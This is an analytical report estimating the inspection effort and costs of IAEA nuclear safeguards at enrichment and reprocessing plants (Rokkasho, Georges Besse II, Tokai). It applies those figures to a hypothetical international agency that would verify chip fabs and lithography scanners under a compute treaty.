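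Other evidence also suggests that large plants need more inspection work. In their 2010 paper, Boyer and colleagues calculated how many cylinders inspectors would have to measure each year for a 50 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. They found that inspectors would need 72 measurements at the 500-tonne plant, 429 at the 3,000-tonne plant and 1,284 at the 9,000-tonne plant, or about a quarter of the cylinders at each. The number of measurements grows with the plant's capacity because the amount inspectors must detect stays at 75 kilograms, however much uranium passes through. A flat 79 PDI is therefore probably too low for a large plant under the traditional approach, and Boyer and colleagues recommended automatic instruments for such plants instead.

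A treaty could also use this kind of formula to limit inspections of fabs. The formula combines a fixed allowance for each site with a variable one that depends on how much sensitive material is there. A compute agency could be allowed a fixed number of days for each fab plus extra days for each scanner, with more for an EUV machine than for an old i-line stepper.

### How well the figures have aged

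All of these planning values are decades old, and some were uncertain from the start. The IAEA called its 1985 discussion of enrichment plants preliminary because it had inspected only a few of them and had no experience of unannounced cascade access. It also warned that comparisons between facilities could mislead, since even a few minutes spent changing camera film count as a PDI. Fishbone and Sanborn could draw on more inspections, but they combined the IAEA's standard values with their own estimates and did not adjust for the size or layout of individual plants.

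The inspectors' task has grown since then. The Hexapartite approach had no specific measures against an operator who ran undeclared uranium through a declared plant, and the Brookhaven researchers wrote that the IAEA did not seriously take up this problem until 2005. Inspectors also began taking wipe samples in cascade halls in 1996. Both changes add work that the 116 PDI did not include and the 79 PDI probably did not either.

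But the basic routine has stayed much the same. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, a 2019 guide for the engineers who build them, describes an annual inventory, usually monthly interim inspections, and unannounced access to the halls. Inspectors aim to have all the uranium that flows through the plant available for checking and to verify a random selection of at least 20 per cent of it. According to the guide, random inspections combined with regular operator declarations can achieve the same result in fewer days.

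The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025) publishes a more recent plan for gas centrifuge plants, listing how long it expects each type of inspection to take and how often each should happen. The inspections average 415 to 595 hours a year, or about 52 to 74 eight-hour days. This is close to Brookhaven's 79 days only by coincidence, because the NRC's inspectors mostly check safety: plant operations, fire protection, radiation and the risk of an accidental chain reaction. Only about 35 hours a year, or four to five days, go to the control and accounting of nuclear material, the part closest to the IAEA's work.

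The NRC can spend so little time inspecting nuclear material partly because it licenses the operator and can punish it. The IAEA has to consider that the state itself might be cheating, so it must measure the uranium independently. A compute agency would be in the IAEA's position. The NRC also plans 56 to 176 hours a year for checks on classified information and who may have access to it, which is more than it plans for nuclear material. Fabs would want similar protection for their secrets, which would add hours to any estimate based on the scanners alone.

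## What an inspector day and its equipment cost

Estimating the cost of a plan of 80 to 120 person-days of inspection (PDI) a year requires a cost per day. The IAEA doesn't bill by the day, so this figure has to be estimated by dividing the agency's spending by the inspection work it reports. The result ranges from about €3,000 to €17,000 per calendar-day in the field, depending mostly on how much of the agency's supporting costs one includes.

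### The 1993 conversion

Fishbone and Sanborn did the division in the simplest way. In 1993 the IAEA's safeguards department had a budget of about $65 million, and its inspectors used 8,153 PDI:

$65 million ÷ 8,153 = $7,972, or about $8,000 per PDI

They called this a very crude conversion. It leaves out $6 million of voluntary contributions, which would raise the result to about $8,700 per PDI. At $8,000 per PDI, the 79 PDI they allowed for a centrifuge plant cost $632,000 a year, and the 9 PDI for a power reactor cost $72,000. US consumer prices have slightly more than doubled since 1993, so $8,000 then is worth about $18,000 today.

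Fishbone and Sanborn used the same ratio to estimate the cost of the treaty they were studying. Its most demanding version needed 29,000 PDI, or about $230 million a year, three and a half times the whole safeguards budget. Using the ratio this way assumes that spending on laboratories, computers and managers grows in proportion to PDI. That is reasonable for a treaty that more than quadruples the work, but it would overstate the cost of a few extra visits.

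The department had about 200 inspectors, so each averaged about 41 PDI a year. Access to facilities therefore took up less than a fifth of the roughly 220 days an inspector works each year after leave and public holidays. Travel and rest days took up some of the remainder, as did preparing visits, writing up findings and training on new instruments.

Fishbone and Sanborn warned that person-days of inspection (PDI) do not convert neatly into numbers of inspectors, partly because one trip can cover several facilities on the same site. They still estimated that the most demanding version of the treaty they considered would need 711 more inspectors. A compute agency that assumed 220 inspection days per inspector would hire fewer than a fifth of the people it needed.

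### The same sum today

The IAEA's recent public summaries give days in the field instead of PDI. In 2023 its inspectors spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications at 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. Verifications are inspections, checks of a plant's design and visits under the wider access rights that many states have granted. The average verification took 4.6 days of inspectors' time, and the average location took about 10 days a year. The IAEA's safeguards department had 848 staff, a regular budget of €162 million and another €28 million in voluntary contributions.

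Massimo Aparo, who heads the department, described the 2023 total as "calendar days" in an IAEA announcement. A count of calendar-days can rise without any extra inspection. In 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, inspectors spent 2,136 additional calendar-days in quarantine, more than 14 per cent of that year's field total.

The amount of field work has changed little since 2023. The IAEA carried out more than 3,150 verifications in 2024 at over 1,380 locations. For 2025 the figure was nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The 14,302 days of 2023 are therefore still a fair divisor for current spending. The IAEA's budget, *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), allots €171.4 million a year to nuclear verification, the same as in 2025:

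€171.4 million ÷ 14,302 = €11,984, or about €12,000 per calendar-day in the field

Comparing costs with 1993 requires the cost per PDI, which means guessing what share of days in the field include access to a facility. If the share is two-thirds, the 14,302 days include about 9,500 PDI, and each costs about €18,000. The cost would be €15,000 if the share were 80 per cent and €24,000 if it were half. Adjusted for inflation and exchange rates, the cost of a PDI seems to have changed little in three decades.

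The work per inspector looks similar too. The IAEA has just over 275 inspectors, and each averages about 52 calendar-days in the field, or 35 PDI at two-thirds of a PDI per calendar-day.

Mixing the two kinds of day in an estimate causes a predictable error. For example, 100 PDI would come to €1.2 million at €12,000 each, but €1.8 million at the PDI price of €18,000.

### Why one more visit costs less

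According to the IAEA, only about 275 of the department's roughly 870 staff regularly go on inspections. Each inspector therefore has about two colleagues who mostly do other work, including running laboratories, maintaining instruments, studying satellite images and assessing the evidence about each state. In 2025 the department collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images, Xinhua reported. It had bought 1,768 images in 2023. Spending more on images raises the average cost per day in the field, even if the cost of a visit stays the same. Information technology has also replaced safeguards equipment as the department's largest expense after staff, according to the IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*.

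Wages and travel provide an estimate of what added inspections would cost. *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024) puts staff costs at 74 per cent of the whole IAEA's operating budget and travel at 4 per cent, or €17.5 million. If the safeguards department spends the same share on staff, it spent about €120 million on 848 people in 2023, or €141,000 each. An inspector probably costs more, because that average includes clerical staff. Spreading €141,000 to €200,000 over 52 days in the field gives €2,700 to €3,800 a day.

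Travel costs are harder to estimate. If travel took four per cent of the 2023 safeguards budget, it would cost about €450 per day in the field. Inspectors surely travel more than most IAEA staff, but even the agency's entire travel budget would come to only about €1,200 per day in the field. An extra day in the field therefore costs roughly €3,200 to €5,100 if the agency has to hire someone. If existing inspectors have time to spare, the agency pays little more than the travel costs.

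An independent agency would also have costs that the department's budget leaves out. The IAEA spends €94.6 million a year on policy, management and administration for all its programmes. Verification accounts for half of the spending on the other programmes, so its share of this overhead would be about €47 million. With that share and voluntary contributions at the 2023 level included, the yearly total is about €247 million, or €17,000 per calendar-day.

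| What the price includes | Per calendar-day in the field | Per PDI (at two-thirds) | 100 PDI a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly hired inspector and travel | €3,200–5,100 | €4,700–7,600 | €0.5–0.8 million |
| The safeguards department's regular budget | €12,000 | €18,000 | €1.8 million |
| The same, with voluntary money | €14,000 | €21,000 | €2.1 million |
| The same, with a share of IAEA administration | €17,000 | €26,000 | €2.6 million |

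The lowest price applies to an established inspectorate adding a few sites, while a compute agency starting from nothing should expect to pay closer to the highest. It might pay even more, because the IAEA gets a lot of free help. Member states develop instruments and software for it, lend it experts and let it test equipment in their facilities. The IAEA says it cannot easily put a total on this support. *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the IAEA's list of needs for donors, says that the regular budget pays for inspections but that new capabilities depend heavily on voluntary support. The verification work that the regular budget did not fund grew from €45.7 million in 2018–2019 to €69.1 million in 2022–2023.

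A chip treaty would save some money because it would not need nuclear laboratories or radiation detectors, though it might need laboratories that can take chips apart.

### What the equipment costs

The IAEA budgeted €18.9 million across the whole agency for equipment and intangible assets such as software in 2025. Even if all of it had gone to safeguards, that would be less than €14,000 for each location where inspectors work. Most of these locations need few instruments, but a complex plant can need many. The same budget sets aside €1.4 million in one year to develop and put in place a safeguards approach for J-MOX, a Japanese plant for making plutonium fuel. That would pay for about 78 person-days of inspection (PDI) at €18,000 each.

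*Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) gives the best description of a full set of instruments for an enrichment plant. Its reference plant has a capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year and eight units of ten cascades each. Every unit has its own main pipes for feed, product and tails, so monitoring each pipe takes 24 online enrichment monitors.

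The monitor clamps onto the pipe. A gamma-ray detector measures the uranium-235 in the gas, after a correction for uranium stuck to the pipe wall. Pressure and temperature readings give the gas's density, and therefore its total uranium. The enrichment is the ratio of uranium-235 to total uranium.

Two other instruments weigh the uranium. Load-cell monitors continuously weigh the cylinders that feed the plant and collect its output. Together with the enrichment monitors, they would let the IAEA calculate a material balance for each unit almost in real time. Cylinder verification stations check whole cylinders as they arrive or before they leave, by weighing them and counting the neutrons produced when alpha particles from uranium-234 hit fluorine. Uranium-234 is enriched along with uranium-235, so the count indicates how much uranium-235 is inside.

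When Goldston and colleagues wrote, the IAEA had just begun to deploy enrichment monitors, while engineers were still developing cylinder stations and a reliable way to share load-cell data.

Public prices for these instruments are scarce, so this estimate assumes that each enrichment monitor costs €50,000 to €200,000 to buy, certify and install. The reference plant's 24 monitors would then cost €1.2 million to €4.8 million. Over a ten-year life, with yearly upkeep at a tenth of that cost, this comes to €240,000 to €960,000 a year. Each PDI avoided saves the agency perhaps €6,000 in wages and travel, so the monitors would have to replace 40 to 160 PDI a year to pay for themselves. They might never replace enough at a small plant, where only 80 to 120 PDI are planned. They could at a large plant, and they would also measure the gas on days when no inspector is present.

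Load-cell monitors could be cheaper for the IAEA because it would share the weighing data with the operator. Goldston and colleagues also see this sharing as a weakness, because it makes the measurement less independent, and they suggest adding flow meters to the main pipes, under IAEA seal. An agency inspecting fabs would face a similar choice. Scanners already record what they expose, and the agency could pay for a trustworthy copy of those records or for separate sensors that the fab does not control.

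Of the IAEA's equipment, cameras and seals would transfer to a fab most easily. In 2023 the IAEA maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and verified 26,000 seals. The seals themselves are a small part of the expense, because someone has to attach each one, record it and later check it for tampering. Checking a traditional metal seal means removing it and sending it to Vienna for examination.

Instruments also create work for inspectors. Goldston and colleagues insist on extremely low false-alarm rates because an alarm may send inspectors to the plant. They add that an operator could defeat the monitors by announcing that a unit was off line for maintenance. The IAEA would then have to visit the cascade hall each time or add more devices, such as remotely read seals on the ports where an operator could connect new pipes. Lithography scanners also stop for maintenance, so inspectors would face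 the same problem whenever a fab's cameras and sensors showed an idle machine.

### Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal

The most intensive inspection of an enrichment programme took place in Iran under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. This 2015 deal between Iran and six world powers capped the number of centrifuges Iran could run and the level to which it could enrich uranium. The IAEA could ask for daily access to the enrichment plant at Natanz, where the first online enrichment monitor for the deal began operating in January 2016. It also monitored stored centrifuges and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, which ordinary safeguards do not usually cover. Tracking scanners from the maker's workshop to the warehouse and the fab under a chip treaty would involve much the same work.

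Yukiya Amano, then the IAEA's director general, said in 2017 that inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar-days a year in Iran. That is about eight inspectors in the country on an average day, and is equal to a fifth of the IAEA's worldwide total in 2023. If each inspector spent 52 days a year in the field, this would take 58 inspectors.

In 2015 the IAEA estimated that the additional work would cost €9.2 million a year, or about €3,100 for each of the 3,000 days. Some of those days would have gone to Iran's ordinary safeguards anyway. If that was true of half of them, the additional days cost about €6,100 each. Adjusted for a decade of inflation, the range is roughly €4,000 to €8,000, a little above the estimate for a newly hired inspector and travel.

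The number of staff suggests that inspections in Iran cost much more than €9.2 million. The IAEA's Office of Verification in Iran reportedly had more than 250 staff. Most came from other parts of the safeguards department, which did not permanently replace them. At €141,000 each, 250 people cost about €35 million a year, or nearly €12,000 per calendar-day in the field, which matches the department's average. The €9.2 million can therefore have covered only the additions to the IAEA's budget. A new agency would have no other departments to borrow staff from, and €9.2 million would pay for only about a quarter of the people needed for a regime like Iran's.

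## What very large nuclear plants show about megafabs

A megafab can hold 150 to 300 scanners, while an old fab may have only a handful. If inspection effort grows in proportion to a site's size, a few megafabs could take up much of an inspectorate's time. Calculations for enrichment plants suggest that the number of checks does grow in proportion to size. The history of plants that reprocess spent reactor fuel suggests that inspectors' work can grow more slowly, but only with a lot of expensive equipment.

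### Why the number of checks follows throughput

In the model by Boyer and colleagues, a detection probability of 50 per cent, or an even chance of catching the loss of 75 kilograms of uranium-235, takes 72 checks a year at the smallest enrichment plant and 1,284 at the largest. The arithmetic starts from the cylinders. A full product cylinder holds about 69 kilograms of uranium-235, so an operator who wants 75 has to tamper with two. If inspectors check a random 29 per cent of the cylinders, they have a 71 per cent chance of missing each one, and about a 50 per cent chance (0.71 × 0.71) of missing both. In general:

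**cylinders to check = N × (1 − β^(1/d))**

N is the number of cylinders, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and d the number of cylinders the operator must tamper with. For the natural uranium fed into the plant d is also 2, and for tails, which hold less uranium-235, it is 3. At the 500-tonne plant, rounding each result up:

feed (115 × 0.293 = 34) + product (53 × 0.293 = 16) + tails (106 × 0.206 = 22) = 72

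A plant with six times the capacity fills six times as many cylinders, but the operator still needs only two or three of them. Inspectors must therefore check the same fraction of a larger number of cylinders. The formula also gives 429 for the middle plant. For the largest plant it gives 1,281, which is the sum of the paper's entries, so the published 1,284 is probably an error.

If an inspector could measure ten cylinders a day, the smallest plant would need about 7 person-days of inspection (PDI) for this work and the largest about 128. Some checks also need a laboratory, because an operator could take a little material from many cylinders instead of emptying two. Boyer and colleagues estimate that the largest plant would need 356 laboratory samples a year, while the IAEA collected fewer than 1,000 samples worldwide in 2025.

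### When measurement error exceeds the target

At a large plant, inspectors could check every cylinder and still miss a diversion. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Reprocessing Plants* (2019), measurement uncertainty tends to be a fixed percentage of the amount measured, so the error in kilograms grows with the flow. Boyer and colleagues used 0.2 per cent for the yearly material balance of an enrichment plant. The smallest plant takes in 6,566 kilograms of uranium-235 a year, which gives a typical error of 13 kilograms. The largest takes in 118,187 kilograms, and its error of 236 kilograms is more than three times the amount inspectors are trying to detect.

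Suppose inspectors set their alarm so that a plant that has lost nothing triggers it one year in 20. If errors are normally distributed, the threshold is 1.645 times the typical error. The last row of the table shows how often the balance alone would reveal a loss of 75 kilograms at that threshold.

| Capacity (tonnes of separative work a year) | 500 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinders of feed, product and tails a year | 274 | 1,644 | 4,932 |
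| Checks for 50% detection probability | 72 | 429 | 1,284 |
| Checks for 20% detection probability | 27 | 153 | 457 |
| Typical error of the yearly balance (kg of uranium-235) | 13 | 79 | 236 |
| Chance that the balance reveals a 75 kg loss | nearly 100% | 24% | 9% |

Extra measurements would help only a little, because part of the error is systematic. A detector that reads slightly high does so for every cylinder.

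Reprocessing plants have a harder version of this problem. They dissolve spent fuel in acid and extract the plutonium, and the IAEA aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of it within a month. The Rokkasho plant in northern Japan can process 800 tonnes of fuel a year. That would yield 4 tonnes of plutonium according to Sekiguchi (2014), or 8 tonnes if plutonium makes up 1 per cent of the fuel. An error of 1 per cent would be 40 to 80 kilograms a year, enough for five to ten bombs by the IAEA's measure.

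Balancing the books more often reduces the error in each balance, but can still miss a series of small thefts. At 8 tonnes a year, about 220 kilograms of plutonium pass through in ten days, and 1 per cent of that is 2.2 kilograms. An operator who took 220 grams every ten days, a tenth of that error, would have 8 kilograms after a year. In *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the US Congress while Rokkasho was under construction, the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth a year at plants much above 100 tonnes. The Office expected cameras, seals and design checks to help, but found their contribution very hard to quantify.

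### The Rokkasho reprocessing plant

The IAEA began work on Rokkasho in 1987, six years before construction started. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) gives the fullest account. From 1988 to 1992, more than 50 experts from five countries, the IAEA and the European Commission met to discuss how to safeguard such a large plant. Japan paid most of the bill. The IAEA opened a project office in 1991, and the team eventually had about 35 members.

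Inspectors checked the plant against its design from 1996 to 2006. They had to trace critical pipes before the operator permanently closed the radioactive cells around them. They also took part in calibrating nearly 100 tanks, witnessing up to three passes for the most important ones.

The finished system includes more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems. It produces about 2 gigabytes of data a day, according to *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New Reprocessing Facilities* (Durst, Therios and colleagues, 2007). Sensors follow the solution in 92 tanks, and neutron detectors estimate the plutonium inside the glove boxes where the operator turns it into powder. Inspectors take samples every ten days. An on-site laboratory, run jointly by the IAEA and Japan since 2005, analyses the samples, which avoids the delay of shipping them to Austria.

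This equipment did not replace the inspectors. Durst and colleagues describe inspectors on site at all times, and list the cost of this among the regime's problems. Smaller plants needed much the same cover. At Karlsruhe in Germany, which processed only about 30 tonnes a year, inspectors were on duty or on call around the clock. At Tokai in Japan, with about 100 tonnes, the IAEA kept one inspector on each of three shifts whenever the plant ran. Round-the-clock inspection is therefore closer to a fixed cost of reprocessing than to a cost per tonne. The number of monitored tanks also rises more slowly than capacity. Inspectors at Karlsruhe followed 25 tanks by copying readings from paper charts, and Rokkasho, with about 27 times Karlsruhe's capacity, has fewer than four times as many monitored tanks.

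The planned and recorded figures for inspection days are not directly comparable. Brookhaven's planners allowed 935 PDI a year for any large reprocessing plant. Keeping one inspector on every shift of every day would take 1,095 PDI, before any extra staff for inventories. The IAEA does not publish a recorded figure for Rokkasho, but Japan publishes figures for its own inspectors. The Nuclear Regulation Authority counted 717 person-days at three reprocessing facilities in 2025, out of 1,954 nationwide. Neither of Japan's reprocessing plants was running. Tokai was being dismantled, and the authority still classed Rokkasho as under construction at the end of 2025. Rokkasho was originally due to be completed in 1997, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant*. It already holds plutonium that inspectors must watch, because tests with spent fuel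 began there in 2006.

The IAEA, the Japanese government and the plant's operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, shared the cost of the safeguards project, and other member states contributed development work and equipment. Neither the total cost nor Rokkasho's share of the IAEA's safeguards resources appears to be public. If the plant ran and used the planning value of 935 PDI a year, it would take about a tenth of the roughly 9,500 PDI that IAEA inspectors now spend worldwide. At €18,000 each, those days would cost about €17 million a year, excluding instruments.

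Japan's spending offers a partial check. Its Nuclear Material Control Center, which carries out most of the national inspections, has 30 inspectors, 40 chemical analysts and a yearly budget of $30 million, according to its *Human and Financial Resources*. The center's inspectors worked 1,810 of the person-days in 2025, so each day cost about $16,600, including laboratories, which is a little less than the estimate for the IAEA. At that rate, the 711 days at reprocessing facilities would have cost about $12 million. Each inspector averaged 60 days, compared with about 35 PDI at the IAEA, perhaps because the center has offices beside the plants at Tokai and Rokkasho.

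### What late design cost

Rokkasho needed expensive changes despite early planning. The operator built and tested a full copy of the tank that measures dissolved fuel before installing the real one, but air trapped under metal sheaths inside the finished tank distorted the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) reports that the operator's contracts made design changes very difficult. The IAEA could not have asked for many changes anyway, because it had not yet decided what it needed.

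The IAEA started on the software for its data systems even later, after the operator had settled the format of its declarations, and the format then had to change. Most of the instruments also lacked a way to authenticate their data, and adding one afterwards raised their cost significantly. The experts of 1988–1992 had recommended sharing the operator's instruments to save money and space. After seeing what it took to make shared instruments trustworthy, Ehinger and Johnson recommended separate ones wherever possible.

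The IAEA now encourages builders to plan for inspection from the first sketches, a practice it calls safeguards by design. Designers can reserve power, cable routes and cabinet space long before anyone knows where the cameras will go. The IAEA began its safeguards project in 2005 for J-MOX, a plutonium fuel plant under construction next to Rokkasho (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, *J-MOX Project*). Japan's representative cited the plant's unattended instruments as a product of safeguards by design (Shimizu, 2026, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Nobody can measure how many inspection days the approach saves at J-MOX until the plant operates.

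### From plutonium to wafers

The comparison with a megafab depends first on what inspectors have to verify. Scanners can be counted exactly, so a larger site doesn't bring a larger measurement error. If an inspector could check 50 machines a day, a site with 300 would take six days and a small fab one. A treaty that only required the declared scanners to be in place could therefore cover a megafab with a longer visit, without inspectors on every shift.

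Output is harder to verify, because a fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month processes 1.2 million a year. Fabs track each wafer, but some break or fail during processing. If a fab could plausibly write off 1 per cent as scrap, 12,000 wafers a year could disappear without an obvious discrepancy. At about 60 large AI chips per wafer, before defects, that is 720,000 chips. Scrap could hide missing wafers in the way that measurement error could hide missing nuclear material at Rokkasho, though inspectors could reduce the problem by requiring the fab to keep its broken wafers.

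Sampling would also work as it does for cylinders. Suppose a treaty aimed to detect the production of 2,000 forbidden wafers a year, enough for about 120,000 chips. For a 50 per cent chance of detection, inspectors would have to examine 416 random wafers at this fab, and 1,248 at a megafab with three times the output. If the treaty instead set the target as a share of output, 416 would be enough at either site, but the megafab could make three times as many forbidden chips before reaching the target. Sampling would not detect wafers that the fab kept out of the records inspectors sampled from.

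Detection can probably take longer for chips than for plutonium, because a wafer spends two or three months in an advanced fab and its chips still need packaging and installation before they can train anything. A treaty might accept detection within three months instead of one, which would weaken the case for a permanent presence. Monitoring instruments would still have to be reliable. Boyer and colleagues found that the largest enrichment plants could go only a week without monitoring data, since more than 16 times the target amount of enriched uranium could leave in that time. The fab above processes about 23,000 wafers a week, enough for 1.4 million large chips.

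Designing verification in early is worthwhile whether inspectors count scanners or check wafers, but the case is stronger for wafers. A missed scanner check is easy to repeat because people can walk up to a scanner at any time, whereas they can't easily re-enter a sealed plutonium cell. A trustworthy record of what each scanner prints would need secure data links and agreed formats, and Rokkasho shows how much these cost when they are added late. Most of the fabs that a treaty would cover already exist, but many of the machines do not. If ASML carries out its expansion plans, the world will have 585 EUV scanners by the end of 2028, about 260 of them built from 2026 onward. Governments could ask for tamper-resistant logs in new machines before agreeing on who would read them.

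## Measured savings from remote monitoring and shared data

Few inspectorates have published how many inspection days their instruments replaced. The clearest record comes from a French enrichment plant, where the IAEA cut its person-days of inspection (PDI) by 60 per cent, although a second inspectorate kept working there as much as before. The saving at a Japanese plutonium site was about 30 per cent. Across the IAEA as a whole, the effect of remote monitoring is small and hard to separate from other changes. A large fab might save 20 to 60 per cent, with 30 per cent the best single guess, but a site where inspectors only count scanners would save little.

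### Georges Besse II

Georges Besse II, which Orano runs at Pierrelatte in France, is one of the largest centrifuge plants in the world. At first, inspectors visited every month, as they did at other centrifuge plants. Orano had to keep all the cylinders that had arrived or left the process since the last visit so that inspectors could measure a random selection. At a plant this large, this took a lot of staff. In *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis*, Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe the system that Orano, the French authorities, Euratom and the IAEA began developing in 2008 to replace those visits.

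The system uses the plant's own instruments. Load cells weigh the cylinders connected to the cascades, and Orano shares the readings every ten minutes. The parties agreed on that interval because more frequent readings could have revealed commercial information or details of the centrifuges. Mass spectrometers on the process lines measure enrichment. Separate accountancy scales weigh every cylinder that enters or leaves the process area.

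The load-cell readings then pass through a data diode, a one-way link, to Euratom's servers in dedicated rooms at the plant. The diode protects Orano because malicious code on the inspectors' computers cannot travel back to the plant's controls.

Software called Inspector Studio, from the European Commission's research centre at Ispra, checks that the uranium entering each module of the plant equals the uranium leaving it as product and tails. It can also calculate the enrichment of the product from the other flows:

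**product enrichment = (uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails) ÷ uranium in product**

In the 500-tonne plant that Boyer and colleagues modelled, for example, the yearly feed contains 6,566 kilograms of uranium-235 and the tails contain 2,890. The other 3,676 kilograms must be in the 73,522 kilograms of product, which makes the product 5 per cent uranium-235. If the operator declared a different enrichment, the figures would not balance.

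An undeclared cylinder of feed would also create a discrepancy in the balance, because a monitored station would record its weight falling as it emptied. Under the old approach, inspectors on a surprise visit could confirm only that the number of connected cylinders matched the declaration, because the cylinders had no unique identifiers.

The IAEA adopted the new approach in November 2020 and suspended its monthly visits. Orano no longer has to hold cylinders for inspectors. The annual inventory remains, with one inspection before it and another after. Design checks and unannounced cascade access also continue. On the unannounced visits, inspectors also sample gas from the main pipes and check which feed stations are occupied, to confirm that the data they received between visits were genuine.

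The planning values in the 1996 Brookhaven study by Dougherty and colleagues suggest where the 60 per cent saving came from. Of the 79 PDI for a centrifuge plant, 54 go to monthly flow checks and interim checks. Replacing them all with two inspections of 2 PDI each would leave 29 PDI, a cut of 63 per cent. If a dozen separate visits to the cascade halls are added to both plans, the total falls from 91 to 41 PDI, a cut of 55 per cent. Cancelled visits can therefore explain the whole saving, but inspectors are still needed for the inventory and the surprise visits.

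Vial and colleagues reported this figure after only a few months of use, during a pandemic that restricted travel. They all worked for bodies involved in the project. They acknowledged that only longer experience would show the overall benefits.

The more important qualification is that Euratom did not reduce its own effort. Its inspectors visit more often than the IAEA's, maintain the computer system and carry out physical checks that the IAEA then authenticates. The saving for the two inspectorates together is therefore:

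**total saving = 60% × the IAEA's share of the original effort**

If the IAEA and Euratom had each done half the work, the total fell by 30 per cent. If Euratom had done two-thirds, the total fell by 20 per cent. These lower figures are the better guide for a compute agency without a regional partner, because it would have to do the work of both.

The IAEA adopted the approach twelve years after development began. The engineers had chosen to collect the weights close to the sensors, at the controllers that run each group of stations, and protecting those connections from cyberattack took considerable effort and money. Vial and colleagues now think that data from the plant's central control system would be good enough if inspectors received it continuously and in real time, though inspectors might then have to be on site more often to confirm that it was authentic. A fab would offer the same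 choice between tapping each scanner and tapping the software that directs the whole factory. Connecting to the factory software would be easier, but the fab could also falsify that data more easily.

### Plutonium plants and the partnership with Euratom

The reprocessing plant at Tokai, Japan, shares a site with plants that convert plutonium and make it into fuel. *The site approach* (Kikuchi, Iso and colleagues) describes a three-year trial that began there in 2008. Japan and the IAEA divided the site into sectors that each contained one kind of material and could span two plants. Unattended detectors and cameras covered most of the flows between sectors, and the operators declared their stocks weekly or monthly. The IAEA planned 30 to 36 random inspections a year, each in a randomly chosen sector with about two hours' notice.

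Japan's national inspectors used about 30 per cent fewer person-days of inspection (PDI) than before. Kikuchi and colleagues thought the IAEA might save a similar share, since its inspectors work alongside Japan's, but this saving was expected rather than recorded.

The PDI count overstates the saving, because two national inspectors had to stand by for the next random visit and waiting outside a facility does not count as inspection. Two people on call for 240 working days make 480 inspector-days a year. A 30 per cent cut would save that many only if the site had previously used 1,600 PDI a year, although the inspectors could presumably do other work while they waited. The IAEA also had resident inspectors at Tokai, and an agency without staff near a fab could not arrive at two hours' notice, even with remote monitoring.

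Larger reductions came from the partnership that the IAEA and Euratom agreed in 1992. *Safeguards in the European Union*, by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, reports that IAEA inspections in the Euratom countries covered by the partnership fell from about 3,000 PDI a year in 1990–91 to about 1,200. Part of the fall came from the closure of two large plants in the same period, and most of the rest came from ending duplication. Before then, inspectors from one body watched the other's inspectors at work, or the two inspected as a joint team. In 1990 they probably took more than 600 samples between them when about half would have been enough. The new rule was "one job, one person", with quality checks so that each body could still reach its own conclusion.

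The plants in the table below make reactor fuel, either from uranium alone or from a mixture of uranium and plutonium oxides (mixed oxide).

| Plant | PDI before | PDI after | Reduction | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel, Germany | 450 | 65 | 86% | Fewer inspections, with one inspector at interim ones |
| Mixed oxide, first plant | 650 | 330 | 49% | End of a labour-intensive tracking scheme; plant partly idle |
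| Mixed oxide, second plant | 410 | 290 | 29% | Normally one IAEA inspector at interim inspections |
| Second plant, forecast | 290 | 150 | 48% | Instruments replace the continuous presence of inspectors |

Only the forecast in the last row depends mainly on instruments. Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected the instruments to reduce inspectors' continuous presence to four or five days a month.

The German plant's 86 per cent reduction reflects the excess in the old arrangement more than the efficiency of the new one. Brookhaven's planners allowed 80 PDI for any plant of this kind, so 65 is ordinary and 450 was excessive. A new agency would have no such excess to remove unless the treaty created it. That could happen if American and Chinese inspectors each insisted on repeating the other's checks, the kind of duplication that Euratom and the IAEA spent the 1990s undoing.

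### Savings across the whole agency

Plants where a new method worked well are more likely to publish their results, so the agency's totals are a useful check on those results. Dougherty and colleagues cited an informal estimate that remote monitoring of reactors and spent-fuel ponds could save 8 to 20 per cent of IAEA inspection effort. That would have been roughly 660 to 1,640 of the 8,200 PDI the agency used in 1993.

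The IAEA began sending data from some of its unattended instruments to headquarters in 1998. It estimated that this saved about 277 PDI in 2010, which is around 3 per cent of both the 1993 total and the roughly 9,500 PDI that inspectors seem to use now. At €6,000 each in wages and travel, those days would be worth about €1.7 million a year, before subtracting the cost of the equipment and the analysts who review the data.

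Remote monitoring has grown a great deal since then. By 2022 the IAEA was receiving more than 1,790 streams of data from 32 states. Smartt's *Remote Monitoring Systems/Remote Data Transmission for International Nuclear Safeguards* attributes the growth to demonstrated savings in effort and cost. Smartt also sees room for further growth as casks of spent fuel accumulate in dry storage and strain inspectors' time. Remote monitoring suits casks because they should stay in place, as should lithography scanners.

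By contrast, a 2024 regression analysis of the IAEA's yearly figures from 1980 to 2022 found that each additional data stream was associated with about 2.5 more person-days of inspection (PDI) a year, holding the other factors in the analysis constant. Each additional state under integrated safeguards was associated with about 176 fewer PDI a year.

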